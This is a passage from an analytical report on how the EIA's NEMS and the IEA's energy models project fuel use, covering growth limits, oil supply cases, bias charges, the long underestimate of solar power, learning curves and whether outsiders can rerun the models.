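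Weights based on past sales hardwire results more strictly. In the IEA's formula for car sales, doubling the weight on electric cars doubles their sales relative to petrol cars, whatever the two cost to own. In the earlier example, where electric cars were cheaper but began with a weight of 20% against 80% for petrol cars, doubling their weight would raise their share of sales from 28% to 44%.

#### Why modellers use limits

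Modellers reply that these rates, weights and limits stand for real obstacles. A landlord has little reason to buy an efficient boiler if the tenant pays the gas bill, and a driver without a garage may have nowhere to charge a car. In *Modeling Technological Change and Diffusion*, an account of how NEMS treats buildings, Kydes and Wade list consumer preferences and equipment lifetimes among the main factors that determine how fast a new technology spreads. A model that ignored them would show people replacing equipment much faster than they really do.

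Limits also prevent all-or-nothing results. A model that only minimises cost gives the whole market to a technology that is 1% cheaper, then to a rival if costs change slightly. Häfele and Rogner acknowledged that their model behaved this way and said that reality mostly does not.

But modellers often have little evidence for the values they choose. DeCarolis and colleagues at the EIA concede that the hurdle rates, growth limits and market share limits in some models "do not have a strong empirical basis". They mean cost-minimising energy models in general, but NEMS uses similar devices. They still want the EIA's next model to represent the "real-world friction" that slows the adoption of new or risky technology.

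Limits prevent the result from turning on a tiny cost difference, but tight limits let the modeller decide it. Keepin suspected that tight limits could also give a model "pseudo-robustness", since results that can't move look stable in tests. The best remedy is probably to measure the obstacles, for example by studying what people bought when prices changed, and to publish a case with looser limits so that readers can see how much the limits matter.

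Some results in the AEO2026 are less constrained. The model builds over five times as much new wind capacity in the case where gas is scarce and expensive as in the case where it is plentiful and cheap. Limits on wind may still matter in some regions, but they don't determine the national total. By contrast, the market share of electric cars in the Counterfactual Baseline stops rising when the federal emission standards stop tightening, so the standards evidently determine most of that result.

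### Oil in the ground

American oil production comes closest to failing the test outright. The EIA's two supply cases move its main supply assumptions up or down by 50%, and oil production in 2050 changes by almost the same percentage:

| Production in 2050 | Most cases | High supply case | Low supply case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil (million barrels a day) | 12.4–12.7 | 18.7 (47–51% more) | 6.4 (48–50% less) |
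| Natural gas (billion cubic feet a day) | 133–151 | 174 (15–31% more) | 82 (38–46% less) |

The match for oil is partly luck, because the EIA changes several inputs at once and their combined effect needn't be 50%. Still, if it had chosen 30%, the range would presumably have been closer to 9–16 million barrels a day. The published range therefore reflects the EIA's choice of percentage more than the uncertainty about the geology.

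Gas output follows the inputs less closely than oil output does, especially when the inputs are raised, probably because gas prices react more. Producers can sell extra oil on the world market without lowering its price much. Gas is harder to ship, so a glut pushes the American price below $3 per million British thermal units, which discourages drilling. In the low supply case, the price rises above $10 and users cut back.

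In the IEA's world model, by contrast, the oil price rises until supply meets demand. Pessimistic assumptions about resources should therefore lead mainly to a higher price and only partly to lower production. Critics have long suspected that this makes it too easy for the model to project enough oil to meet demand.

Aleklett, Höök and colleagues (2010), in *The Peak of the Oil Age*, made that case against the Reference Scenario in WEO-2008. They divided the projected supply into six parts, four of them crude oil, and examined the crude oil through its **depletion rate**, the share of the remaining recoverable oil that producers extract each year. If $R$ is the remaining oil and $d$ the depletion rate, yearly production is

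$$P = d \times R$$

If a group of fields has 1,000 billion barrels left, it produces 82 million barrels a day at a depletion rate of 3% and 55 million at 2%. A projection that looks modest as a total can therefore require producers to deplete their fields faster than they ever have.

Aleklett and colleagues concluded that crude oil production in 2030 would be about 55 million barrels a day, compared with the IEA's projection of 75 million. They put the total supply of oil, including other liquids, at 75 million barrels a day, about 26 million below the IEA's figure. *The Peak of the Oil Age* says that world production had "very probably passed its maximum" and advises policymakers to rethink their plans for economic growth.

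That was wrong. World demand kept growing and reached about 103 million barrels a day in 2024, by the IEA's figures, far more than the 75 million that the critics expected the world to produce in 2030. American shale wells supplied much of the increase. The critics were right that the IEA's result depended on how fast producers could extract the oil, but their own result depended on this too. For a given amount of remaining oil, production in the formula is proportional to the depletion rate. The formula also can't be used to predict how much high prices and new drilling methods will increase $R$.

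### Two opposite charges of bias

Klaus Mohn, a Norwegian economist, argues that the IEA's assumptions lean in one direction, towards the past. In *The gravity of status quo* (2020), he reviews how the WEO treats the economy, technological change and investment in renewable energy, and finds a bias in favour of fossil fuels. He suggests that the bias could be accidental, the result of cautious professionals and a model in which much of the equipment is long-lived and costly to replace. But he adds that it would also fit the interests of the IEA's member countries and the agency's close connections to the oil industry.

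The accidental explanation fits what the IEA has published about its model. The model uses weights based on past sales, which favour petrol cars, and limits on new technologies, which favour old ones. These features would bias the results towards the status quo whoever ran the model, so the bias alone is not evidence of pressure from oil producers.

The NCEA makes the opposite charge, listing 23 "flawed assumptions" behind the oil projections in WEO-2024. These include the assumptions that governments will stick to their electric car policies and that sales of these cars will keep accelerating. In that edition's STEPS, electric cars rise from 18% of world car sales in 2023 to about 45% in 2030. In its January 2026 critique of WEO-2025, the NCEA says that STEPS still relies on policies that governments are weakening or abandoning.

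The share of electric cars affects oil demand almost directly. In the STEPS of WEO-2025, electric cars displace over 10 million barrels of oil a day by 2035. If 30% fewer were on the road, oil demand would be about 3 million barrels a day higher.

Events so far support parts of both arguments. Mohn's is strongest on solar power, which the IEA underestimated for many years. According to the NCEA, fossil fuels' share of the world's energy fell from 87% in 2010 to 80.6% in 2024. But demand for oil, for gas and for coal each reached a record in 2025.

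The IEA's own revisions support the NCEA. Between WEO-2024 and WEO-2025, the agency raised its STEPS projections for 2035 by 1.3 million barrels a day for oil, 9% for gas and 10% for coal. These revisions show that the IEA came to regard its earlier figures as too low, although the new figures are still projections, not outcomes. The NCEA is also right that American policy on electric cars has reversed.

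The NCEA's case is weaker for the world as a whole. Much of its evidence of a slowdown comes from Western carmakers and governments, but by its own account China bought about 10 million of the 17 million electric cars sold in 2024. The NCEA attributes this to subsidies. Subsidies may explain how the Chinese market grew, but the cars still use no petrol. The IEA has since reported that the 2026 war led more people to buy electric cars.

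Both charges can be true, because fossil fuels supply whatever energy other sources don't. Suppose an outlook projects total energy use of 100 units, with 20 from clean sources and 80 from fossil fuels. If the world actually uses 106 units and gets 24 from clean sources, fossil fuels supply 82. The outlook then underestimated both clean energy, as Mohn would expect, and fossil fuels, as the NCEA would expect.

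A fall in oil consumption in 2026 wouldn't show that demand has peaked, because the war has kept Gulf oil off the market.

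## Why did both agencies underestimate solar power for so long?

Solar power is the best evidence for Mohn's charge that the IEA leans towards the status quo. For most of two decades, the agency's central scenario projected that the world would add about as many solar panels each year as it had just added, while actual additions kept climbing. The EIA also projected too little wind and solar power, but much of its error came from assuming that American tax credits would expire on dates that Congress kept moving. The IEA blames policy changes too, but that explanation is weaker in its case. Its limits on growth and overly high cost assumptions probably mattered more, and each made the other worse.

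### The record

In May 2017 Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, posted a chart on Twitter that critics of the IEA have used ever since. According to Green Car Reports (2017), it plots how many gigawatts of solar power each WEO since 2002 projected the world would add per year. A thick black line shows actual additions, which rise ever more steeply. The projections branch off this line and run nearly level. Each starts higher than the last, because the IEA has updated its data, but is about as flat. Hoekstra said that every edition since 2002 had assumed that solar "would hardly grow or even contract" (quoted by 24/7 Wall St., 2017).

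Individual editions support his point. In the New Policies Scenario of WEO-2015, the forerunner of STEPS, yearly solar additions stay below their 2013 level until at least 2035, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. Market analysts were already expecting a record 55 to 60 GW for 2015. WEO-2018 came out more than a year after the chart, and its central scenario had additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added 605 GW in 2025, by the IEA's count as reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

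Errors in yearly additions accumulate in the total. Metayer, Breyer and Fell (2015) reviewed the WEOs from 1994 to 2014 for the Energy Watch Group, a German non-profit that campaigns for renewables, and Lappeenranta University of Technology in Finland. According to pv magazine, they found that the world had reached 180 GW of solar capacity in January 2015, a total that WEO-2010 had projected for 2024. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026) reports that the IEA puts capacity at about 2,800 GW at the end of 2025. Subtracting that year's additions of just over 600 GW leaves about 2,200 GW for 2024, or about twelve times the projection.

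In 2025, Christian Breyer's group at Lappeenranta reviewed every edition of the IEA's World Energy Outlook since 1993. The group concluded that even the most progressive scenarios had vastly underestimated renewables, and solar most of all, according to pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development*. Sven Teske of the University of Technology Sydney reached a similar conclusion about the editions from 2000 to 2020. According to the university's summary, his review also showed that the IEA was too optimistic about nuclear power and about carbon capture and storage (CCS), which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and buries it.

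In *Looking the wrong way* (2016), Alexander Gilbert and Benjamin Sovacool compared about a decade of AEOs with what happened in the United States. They found that the EIA had consistently projected too little renewable electricity, especially from wind and solar power.

Differences in how solar capacity is counted are too small to explain errors of this size. For the end of 2025, the industry group SolarPower Europe gives a total of more than 3,000 GW, according to PV Tech, while *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports a total of 2,393 GW from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). Part of the gap probably comes from whether statisticians record what the panels can produce or what the plant can deliver to the grid, which is usually less. The choice of count could therefore explain why a projection misses by 10 or 20%, but not why it misses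 by a factor of twelve.

### Expiring credits in the United States

Following its current-law rule, the EIA assumed in its Reference case that the two main US tax credits for renewable power would end on whatever date the law gave at the time. One credit pays wind farms for each kilowatt-hour. Congress created it in 1992, let it expire in 1999, 2001 and 2003, and revived it within a year each time. The other refunds part of the cost of building solar plants. Congress raised it to 30% in 2005, at first for two years, then extended it in 2006, 2008, 2015, 2020 and 2022.

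A credit's end date matters so much because NEMS builds only plants with a value-to-cost ratio of at least 1. The solar farm from the first section produces electricity for 4.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a 30% credit on its building cost would reduce that to about 3.5 cents. If the electricity is worth 4 cents, the ratio is 1.14 with the credit and 0.87 without it. The linear program therefore stops building solar farms in the year the credit ends, although the market-sharing step still adds some that narrowly miss the cutoff. A real industry would also slow down if the credit ended, but Congress usually renewed it.

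The EIA knew that expiring tax credits might be extended, and from AEO2010 to AEO2014 it published a "No Sunset" case in which they stayed in place. The Reference case therefore failed partly because of how people used it.

But the credits can't explain the whole American error. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, recalls in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that he and colleagues found three layers of limits on wind power in the AEO1999 version of NEMS, which kept wind from spreading even when they added a high carbon tax. A carbon tax helps wind at least as much as a tax credit does, so a permanent credit would probably have run into the same limits in that version.

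The AEO2026 assumes that tax credits will end early, as the 2025 tax law requires, so its solar projection will be too low again if a later Congress restores them.

### The IEA's defence

At a press event for WEO-2015 in November 2015, a Guardian journalist asked Fatih Birol about the low solar figures. According to pv magazine, he replied that 95% of the agency's renewable projections, meaning hydropower and wind, had been "on the dot", and that solar made up only 0.1% of the world's energy. He said the projections assume the government support in place on the day the IEA makes them, and "if the policies change, the numbers do change as well". He added that the solar numbers were also right in the agency's climate scenario, which assumed strong support for solar.

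The argument that solar was too small to matter was reasonable at the time. An error in 0.1% of the energy supply hardly affects a projection of total energy use, and an agency with limited staff has reason to focus elsewhere. But a small source that doubles every two or three years doesn't stay small over a 25-year projection. The argument no longer holds now that solar generates over 8% of the world's electricity. According to IEA figures reported by pv magazine USA (2026), solar met 27% of the growth in energy demand in 2025, more than any other source.

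The more serious part of the defence is about policy, and some outsiders accept it. Glen Peters of Norway's Center for International Climate Research told Energy Monitor in 2020 that the IEA analyses existing policies and couldn't have known that countries would strengthen them. On this view, anybody should expect a central scenario to turn out too low.

Paul Mainwood, a former McKinsey consultant, disputes this in Corporate Knights' *Flawed forecasts*. Before WEO-2018 came out, he predicted in writing that the IEA would raise its renewables figures by 10%, as it had in previous years, and he says this was about right. He argues that world policy on renewables hadn't become 10% stronger every year. He adds that the error came almost entirely from solar and wind. Geothermal, wave and tidal power depend at least as much on government support, so if policy were the cause, the IEA should have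 underestimated those too.

Revisions that outsiders can predict are a bad sign in a forecast, because the forecaster could have made them earlier. They would be less of a problem in a projection that holds policy fixed while governments keep strengthening it. This defense depends on whether the solar projections are accurate under strong policies, as Birol said they were.

Some short-run evidence supports him. A review of WEO-2016 in Energi og Klima, a Norwegian climate publication, found that the strict climate scenario best fitted the historical trend in solar additions. Later figures go against him. According to Koomey's comparison, yearly additions in WEO-2018 are about twice as high by 2040 in the climate scenario as in the central one. The central scenario has 90 GW of additions in 2035 and somewhat more afterwards, so the climate scenario reaches perhaps 200 GW a year by 2040. The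 world added three times as much in 2025, 15 years earlier, without adopting anything like the policies that scenario assumes. Breyer's finding about the most progressive scenarios is also evidence against him.

Even without China, which did adopt such policies, the world added 237 GW in 2025, which is also more than the climate scenario's figure for the whole world. China added the other 368 of the 605 GW. Its government has supported solar manufacturers for years, which probably explains some of the fall in prices everywhere.

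#### Why unchanged policy gave flat additions

Koomey adds that the IEA can't blame its underestimates on expiring policies, as the EIA can, because the New Policies Scenario assumed that policies due to lapse would be renewed. If policy had driven ten years of rapid growth, he asks, why would growth stop as soon as policy stayed the same?

Whether it makes sense to project flat annual additions of solar power depends on the kind of policy. If a government auctions contracts for 10 GW every year, it gets 10 GW every year, however cheap the panels become. If it instead offers everyone the same payment per kilowatt-hour, people build more panels as they get cheaper, until the government can no longer afford the payments or decides to end them. Flat additions make sense only in the first case, and only until solar power is cheap enough for people to build it without a subsidy. The IEA's projections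 therefore assumed that solar would go on needing one.

### Starting costs and financing

A reviewer for Energi og Klima, who had written a master's thesis on the World Energy Model, thinks the main fault was the assumption that solar power could not compete without policy support. The IEA set solar's starting cost so high that the model added solar only where policy required it. The reviewer grants that this was "not an entirely unreasonable assumption", because subsidies drove most of the market at the time.

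Old data alone can cause a large error when prices fall as fast as solar's have. The cost of installing solar power fell by 88% between 2010 and 2025, or about 13% a year, according to IRENA figures reported by Kizhakedath. At that rate, two-year-old cost data are about a third too high and four-year-old data about three-quarters too high. The Norwegian review estimates that the costs published with WEO-2014 came from 2012 or earlier, and the IEA published none with the next two editions. The same delay would matter little for a coal plant, whose cost barely changes from year to year.

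Mainwood adds that industry watchers had complained by 2012 that the IEA's figures for solar costs were several times the market price. He says the agency later used IRENA's data for past costs but replaced IRENA's projections with figures 20 to 30% higher.

The IEA's own revisions are better evidence because they show how its projections changed when an input did. For WEO-2020, the IEA made a major update to the assumed cost of financing wind and solar plants, which significantly raised its projections for renewables, according to Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'*. The size of the effect isn't surprising, because the cost of solar power depends heavily on the discount rate. The IEA could have learned that banks were lending to solar developers on better terms even if policy hadn't changed.

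### How low additions keep costs high

High starting costs distort projections more in a model with a learning curve, because each year's additions affect later costs. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose the world has 1,000 GW of solar panels, it added 200 GW last year, and costs fall by 20% with each doubling of total capacity. One projection keeps additions at 200 GW a year, while another has them grow by 25% a year, from 250 GW in the first year to 1,863 GW in the tenth.

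| | Total, flat additions (GW) | Cost, flat additions | Total, growing additions (GW) | Cost, growing additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| After 5 years | 2,000 | 80 | 3,052 | 70 |
| After 10 years | 3,000 | 70 | 9,313 | 49 |

Costs fall by about 30% over ten years in the flat case and by about 51% in the growing case, so solar power ends up 44% more expensive in the flat case, although both use the same learning rate. If a modeller starts with a cost that is too high, the model adds little solar capacity. That leaves little room for learning, which keeps costs high and additions low in later years. Energi og Klima describes the same loop in the WEO, where costs stayed high "despite using a high learning rate".

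The loop makes an existing error larger, but it can't produce a flat projection by itself. Even in the flat case, solar power is 30% cheaper after ten years, and cheaper power should attract more buyers. Koomey makes this objection to the WEO's projections of about 100 GW a year for two decades. Either solar was still too expensive even at the lower cost, or something other than cost was holding it back.

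#### Was the learning rate itself too low?

Critics disagree about whether the IEA underestimated solar's learning rate, the percentage by which costs fall with each doubling of cumulative capacity. Mainwood says the IEA assumed a rate much lower than the industry's 20% or more. The Norwegian review describes the IEA's rate as high and attributes the underestimate of solar to the IEA's low projections of capacity additions.

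The record since 2010 suggests that even a 20% learning rate would have been too low. The world had about 40 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2010, and by IRENA's count the total has doubled about six times since. At 20% per doubling, a cost of $1,000 would have fallen to $262. The actual fall of 88% brings it to $120, or about 30% per doubling. That rate overstates how fast the technology itself improved, because it covers whole solar plants and some of the fall came from more building in countries where labour is cheap. Still, a modeller in 2010 who knew exactly how much capacity would be added and used a 20% learning rate would have projected solar power in 2025 to cost about twice as much as it does.

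The EIA assumes that learning will slow. After three doublings, panels that now cost $1,000 would cost $648 at the AEO2026's learning rates and $512 at a constant rate of 20%. Learning may well slow as panels mature, but it has shown no sign of slowing in the last 15 years.

### Limits on growth, and the value of variable power

Koomey suspects that a cap on the share of wind and solar power may have produced the IEA's flat lines, but he had no access to the model. He finds it strange that such a cap would start to restrict growth in the first year of every projection, when it had "clearly" not affected growth much before then.

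In the Current Policies Scenario of WEO-2025, solar additions average 540 GW a year to 2035, about their 2024 level. pv magazine reports that the IEA's main reason is the growing difficulty of integrating solar power into the grid. The agency has evidence for this concern. According to Mercom India's *Global Renewable Capacity to Reach 4,600 GW by 2030*, the world spent 60 cents on grids for every dollar spent on power generation a decade ago, and now spends closer to 40 cents. But poor grids would more plausibly slow solar power in some countries and some years than hold global additions at one level for a decade. The 540 GW projection looks much more like the 2024 figure carried forward than the result of a calculation about grids.

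Another possible cause is that the IEA's old model undervalued power from weather-dependent plants. It used one yearly demand curve for each region and one ranking of power plants by cost. According to Energi og Klima, this hid when, and for which customers, solar power was already the cheapest choice. For instance, a shop owner who runs air conditioning at noon compares the cost of rooftop panels with the retail price of electricity, not with the running cost of a coal plant. Energi og Klima also points out that the IEA's new hourly model was biased in the other direction, because it left out the cost of the extra power lines that solar and wind farms need.

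Two facts suggest that this cause was minor. First, the review calls the hourly model a huge improvement, but two years after its introduction WEO-2018 still projected additions falling to 90 GW. This evidence isn't conclusive, because it is unclear how much the hourly results influenced the main model. Second, the serious drawbacks of variable power appear only when a region has a lot of it. While solar supplied a tiny share of the world's energy, a model could have significantly over- or undervalued it with little effect on how much to build. The issue matters far more for projections made now.

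### Caution and institutional habit

Nearly all these inputs were too pessimistic about solar. If they had been independent guesses, some should have been too optimistic, so the pattern needs to be explained in terms of the people who chose them.

Jesse Scott of the German think tank Agora Energiewende told Energy Monitor that the IEA's staff were careful analysts who concentrated on "what works rather than what might work in the future". She said that if they had talked to manufacturers, they would have learned that making solar panels was more like making mobile phones than building power stations, and that output could rise and prices fall very quickly. Hans-Josef Fell of the Energy Watch Group instead blames the agency's roots in the oil industry and the interests of some member countries.

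Teske's findings suggest that caution does not fully explain the underestimates. Cautious analysts should also have doubted carbon capture and storage, for which he says not one commercially viable project had appeared in the ten years to 2020. The IEA was more hopeful about large plants of the kind its members' utilities and oil companies already knew how to build. Familiarity would explain that pattern without any political pressure.

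Pressure also can't explain why so many others made the same mistake. Walburga Hemetsberger, the head of the lobby group SolarPower Europe, told Energy Monitor that "all analysts – including ourselves – underestimated" how fast solar would develop. Her group has an incentive to project high numbers. But she added that the IEA was usually at the conservative end of the range.

### Forecasting from past cost trends

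In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Joule, 2022), Rupert Way, Matthew Ives, Penny Mealy and Doyne Farmer collected 2,905 projections, made with large climate-economy models, of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. The researchers propose estimating both the trend and the uncertainty from historical data instead, without cost floors or expert adjustments.

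The method builds on the same learning curve that the agencies use, but adds a random term. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, set out the version for costs that depend on cumulative production:

$$\log c_{t+1} - \log c_t = -b\,(\log Q_{t+1} - \log Q_t) + \eta_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost in year $t$, $Q_t$ is the total ever built, $b$ is the learning exponent, and $\eta_t$ is a random shock, such as a shortage of silicon. Shocks accumulate, so forecasts further ahead are less certain. In the illustration with growing additions, the cost falls from 100 to 49 after ten years. If yearly shocks are independent and typically 10%, the typical error after ten years is about $10\% \times \sqrt{10} \approx 32\%$, and the cost has roughly a 68% chance of being between 36 and 67. The real method also allows for shocks that carry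 over from one year to the next and for uncertainty about $b$ itself.

Lafond and colleagues tested the method on past data for 51 products and technologies. They estimated $b$ and the size of the shocks from the data available up to, say, 1990, forecast the following years, and compared the actual forecast errors with those expected under the method. They found that it worked reasonably well. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) reports a similar test of a simpler rule, in which costs fall by a steady percentage each year regardless of how much is built. The two rules often give similar results because the total built has usually grown at a fairly steady rate too.

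Way and colleagues then applied the method to whole energy systems. They concluded that replacing fossil fuels by about 2050 would probably save trillions of dollars, even before counting any benefit to the climate.

The main objection also rests on the similarity between the two rules. If production and time rise together, cost data can't show which of them makes a technology cheaper. The economist William Nordhaus argued in *The Perils of the Learning Model* (2014) that modellers who attribute the whole fall in cost to production will overestimate learning, and will then recommend building a lot of whatever has the highest learning rate. For solar power, this problem matters more for policy than for forecasting. A forecaster who expects production to keep growing as before gets about the same cost from either rule. But if half of the past fall came from general progress in electronics,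 a government that doubles its solar programme will reduce costs much less than it hoped.

People keep long records mainly of technologies that succeeded, so a test on 51 of them may overstate the method's accuracy. A global cost trend is also a poor guide to what a solar farm will cost in a particular country, where permits, wages and interest rates matter as much as panels. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) examines costs at the national level.

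Most importantly for the IEA's record, the equation needs $Q$ as an input. It converts a path of additions into a range of costs, so the IEA's flat additions would have produced a modest fall in costs. Way and colleagues get a much steeper fall partly because their fast scenario assumes that solar power keeps growing at its historical rate for another decade before slowing down. That assumption about deployment was better than the IEA's, but the tests on past costs don't validate it. In the illustration, growth of 25% a year requires the world to install 1,863 GW in the tenth year, about three times the 2025 record. Growth has to slow at some point, and a learning curve can't be used to predict when.

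### Has the bias gone?

The underestimate has become much smaller in the IEA's short-term forecasts, which are distinct from its scenarios. As late as 2021, the agency raised its forecast of wind and solar growth for that year and the next by 25%, according to Carbon Brief. By contrast, in autumn 2025 it expected almost 600 GW of new solar capacity for that year, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, and it later counted 605 GW. That forecast came when the year was nearly over, so it is only a weak test.

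For 2026, the IEA expected a drop to just over 500 GW. SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026* (2026) also expects a fall, but of only 8%, which would mean about 557 GW if applied to the IEA's figure for 2025. The cause is China, where SolarPower Europe expects a drop of 24% after the government changed the rules for selling solar power. Birol described this kind of policy change in 2015, but the changes he described had the opposite effect.

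The forecasts of the IEA and SolarPower Europe, an industry lobby group, are now fairly close for the next few years too. The IEA forecasts 3,600 GW of new solar capacity from 2026 to 2031, or 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). SolarPower Europe's medium scenario implies about 700 GW a year to 2030, but it also counts about 10% more capacity than the IEA does for the same year. If both counted capacity the same way, the IEA's forecast would be less than 10% lower. SolarPower Europe has also just cut its projection for 2030 from 7,100 GW to 6,600 GW, so the industry's more optimistic figures are no longer a reliable guide to where the IEA is wrong.

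The long-term scenarios have changed less. The Current Policies Scenario keeps solar additions level at 540 GW a year. In the STEPS of WEO-2025, solar output grows about fourfold between 2024 and 2035 and nearly ninefold by 2050, according to Evans. Since output was about 2,200 terawatt-hours in 2024, this means it rises by about 600 terawatt-hours a year until 2035 and roughly 700 a year after that. Output rose by 600 terawatt-hours in 2025 alone, so even the STEPS, the more favourable of the two scenarios, continues the latest yearly increase in nearly a straight line, as the editions in Hoekstra's chart did. The same is probably true of WEO-2026, since Evans found little change in the main scenarios.

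Critics expect the agencies to keep underestimating solar. Hannam (2026), in *Reality keeps surprising the IEA*, presents a chart from a new book on the agency's solar record, and the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) finds that solar is still growing faster than expected. The critics may be right, but projecting constant annual additions is more reasonable at 600 GW a year than it was at 40. Solar now supplies enough electricity to push down midday prices in many places, and the largest market is shrinking, at least for now. If panels last 30 years, installing 600 GW a year would also raise total capacity to about 18,000 GW, more than six times the present level, before all new panels were needed to replace old ones.

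Correcting the IEA's figures for the old bias is also risky. Mainwood tried it after WEO-2018 by adding 10% a year to the agency's projections. His result, which he warned readers to treat with care, was that renewables would supply more than half of the world's electricity by 2030. They supplied about a third in 2024, and in the Current Policies Scenario they still supply just under half in 2035. Solar power exceeded the IEA's projections by far more than he assumed, but hydropower, which makes up much of the rest of renewable generation, did not.

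## Can outsiders check the models?

Koomey suspected that a cap had held back solar power in the IEA's projections, but he couldn't check because he had no access to the agency's model. He and his colleagues found the limits on wind power in NEMS by running it themselves. Outsiders can still run NEMS if they have patience and can pay for the software, but the IEA doesn't offer its model to outsiders at all. Access to NEMS has helped critics explain the EIA's errors much more than it has helped prevent them.

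### Four levels of openness

A modeller can publish a model's assumptions, its equations, its code and data, or a complete package that outsiders can run to reproduce the results.

The one-fuel market used earlier to explain NEMS shows why these differ. Its assumptions are a few numbers about buyers and producers, and its equations are two lines that cross at 57 units. Suppose the modeller reports sales of 40 because the code contains a cap that the documentation doesn't mention. A reader with only the equations can tell that something is missing, but not what. (In a model with thousands of equations, they probably couldn't tell even that.) A reader with the code can find the cap, and one who can run the model can also raise it and see how much it matters.

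| What outsiders can get | NEMS | GEC Model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Yes: reports on the main assumptions, the cases and the laws they include | Partly: selected inputs, such as population, fuel prices and the costs of over 25 types of power plant |
| Equations | Yes: documentation for every module | Partly: the main formulas, in documentation last published in full in 2025 |
| Code and data | Mostly: on the website GitHub, but without S&P Global's economic model | No |
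| A model that a stranger can run and get the same answer | In principle: with paid software, and 14 to 18 hours for a typical run | No |

The IEA's GEC Model is close to a **black box**, a model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose calculations they can't check or rerun. The IEA explains how the model divides car sales and ranks power plants, but outsiders can't confirm that the published figures follow from those formulas.

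### The case for repeatable results

*The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models* (DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi, 2012) argues that outsiders should be able to rerun any model analysis meant to inform public policy. It is one of the most thorough arguments for opening energy models. Joseph DeCarolis, then an engineer at North Carolina State University, later became head of the EIA.

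The paper starts from the difficulty of testing long-term energy models against events. It takes four conditions for such testing from earlier work on model validation. Researchers must be able to observe the system being modelled, its causes and effects must work the same way over time, it must not depend on things the model leaves out, and there must be enough data to test predictions. The paper finds that long-term energy models meet only the last condition. A 30-year projection takes 30 years to check, by which time it is no longer useful for planning. New technologies and political shifts also change how the energy system works, so a model that did well in the past may do badly in future.

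This is somewhat overstated. Errors over five or ten years do contain useful information, and the prediction intervals that Kaack and colleagues built from them did better than the EIA's side cases. But a track record can't show whether a model got a figure right for the right reasons.

Outsiders can at least check whether a model does what its makers say. DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi list three things that closed code can hide: programming errors, value judgements that drive the results, and inputs for which a small change greatly alters the results. They cite an estimate that programs contain one to ten errors per thousand lines, which would mean 100 to 1,000 errors in a model with 100,000 lines. Most are probably harmless, but nobody can tell from the results which ones aren't. Academic journals provide little protection because they don't require referees to run the model. Referees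 mostly compare the results with other studies and their own intuition.

The researchers also surveyed 12 models that had appeared repeatedly at a leading energy modelling conference between 2001 and 2011. Only three had both code and data that people could download without asking the modellers. The IEA offered neither for its World Energy Model. The EIA gave out most of NEMS to people who asked for a password, but the researchers say it did little to encourage outside checks. The EIA had written in 2009 that few people outside the Energy Department used NEMS because it was complex and needed expensive software.

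*On Energy Policy Models* (1983), by David Freedman, Thomas Rothenberg and Richard Sutch of the University of California, Berkeley, criticised the government's energy models of the day for relying on weak data and untested assumptions. Open code makes both problems easier to find, but it doesn't fix them.

Modellers may keep their code private to protect their intellectual property, or because they fear that outsiders will misuse the model, demand free help or find embarrassing mistakes. DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi reply that nobody is entitled to free help, and that if everyone has the model, experts can expose those who misuse it. The second reply is a bit optimistic, because a lobby group can publicise a misleading run long before anyone shows what is wrong with it. But keeping models closed doesn't prevent misuse either. Both sides of the fight over American LNG exports misused the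 agencies' projections by treating them as forecasts, without running any model.

A more serious problem is that studies based on an open model aren't necessarily open themselves. The economist William Nordhaus published the code of DICE, a small model of climate change and the economy, and other researchers produced many variants, but none of those in the 2012 survey came with public code. Even strict open-source licences usually require people to share their changes only if they distribute the software, and publishing a paper doesn't count as distribution. So a consultant's report that relies on a modified NEMS can be as hard to check as an IEA scenario.

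### What it takes to run NEMS

DeCarolis led the EIA under President Biden, and by 2024 the agency had put NEMS on GitHub, where anyone can download it without a password. His successor, Tristan Abbey, has kept the policy. "We check our work, and you should feel free to do the same," he writes in the foreword to AEO2026.

Taking up this offer isn't easy. The EIA's 2024 instructions call for licences for three commercial optimisation programs, a 2012 version of the statistical language R, and a component that its maker no longer supports. The hardware is less of an obstacle. One copy of the model can run on a Windows computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, though a finished run fills about 30 gigabytes of disk space. Someone who only wants to test a demand module, such as the one for homes, can run it separately in a few minutes. The EIA has since removed many of the outside packages, but the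 electricity module now relies more heavily on one of the commercial programs.

Outsiders can run NEMS, but reproducing the EIA's results is harder. The economic model belongs to S&P Global, so outsiders need a license for it to run the feedback between energy and the economy. NEMS also works with fixed economic inputs, but the EIA used the feedback in every AEO2026 case. The first version on GitHub also differed slightly from the one used for the AEO2023, because the EIA had updated some of the software and several data series. These differences are probably small, but an outsider whose results are slightly off can't easily tell whether the cause is the update, the missing feedback or their own mistake.

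The EIA's working paper of October 2024, by DeCarolis and 12 colleagues, openly acknowledges these problems. They say the code is hard to use because 30 years of additions have made NEMS a patchwork of modules in different programming languages. Their other main complaint is that NEMS is slow. It solves its modules in turn, so the slowest one largely determines how long a run takes. If one module takes two of the four hours in a cycle, and extra detail doubles that, a four-cycle run takes 24 hours instead of 16. The paper says that concerns about run time can therefore determine which improvements the EIA makes.

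Slow runs also limit what anyone can learn about uncertainty. At 16 hours per run, a study of 1,000 runs, each with slightly different inputs, would take about 22 months on a computer that does one run at a time. The EIA could spread the work over many machines, but most outsiders couldn't, so they can test a few assumptions at most.

### What happened to BlueSky

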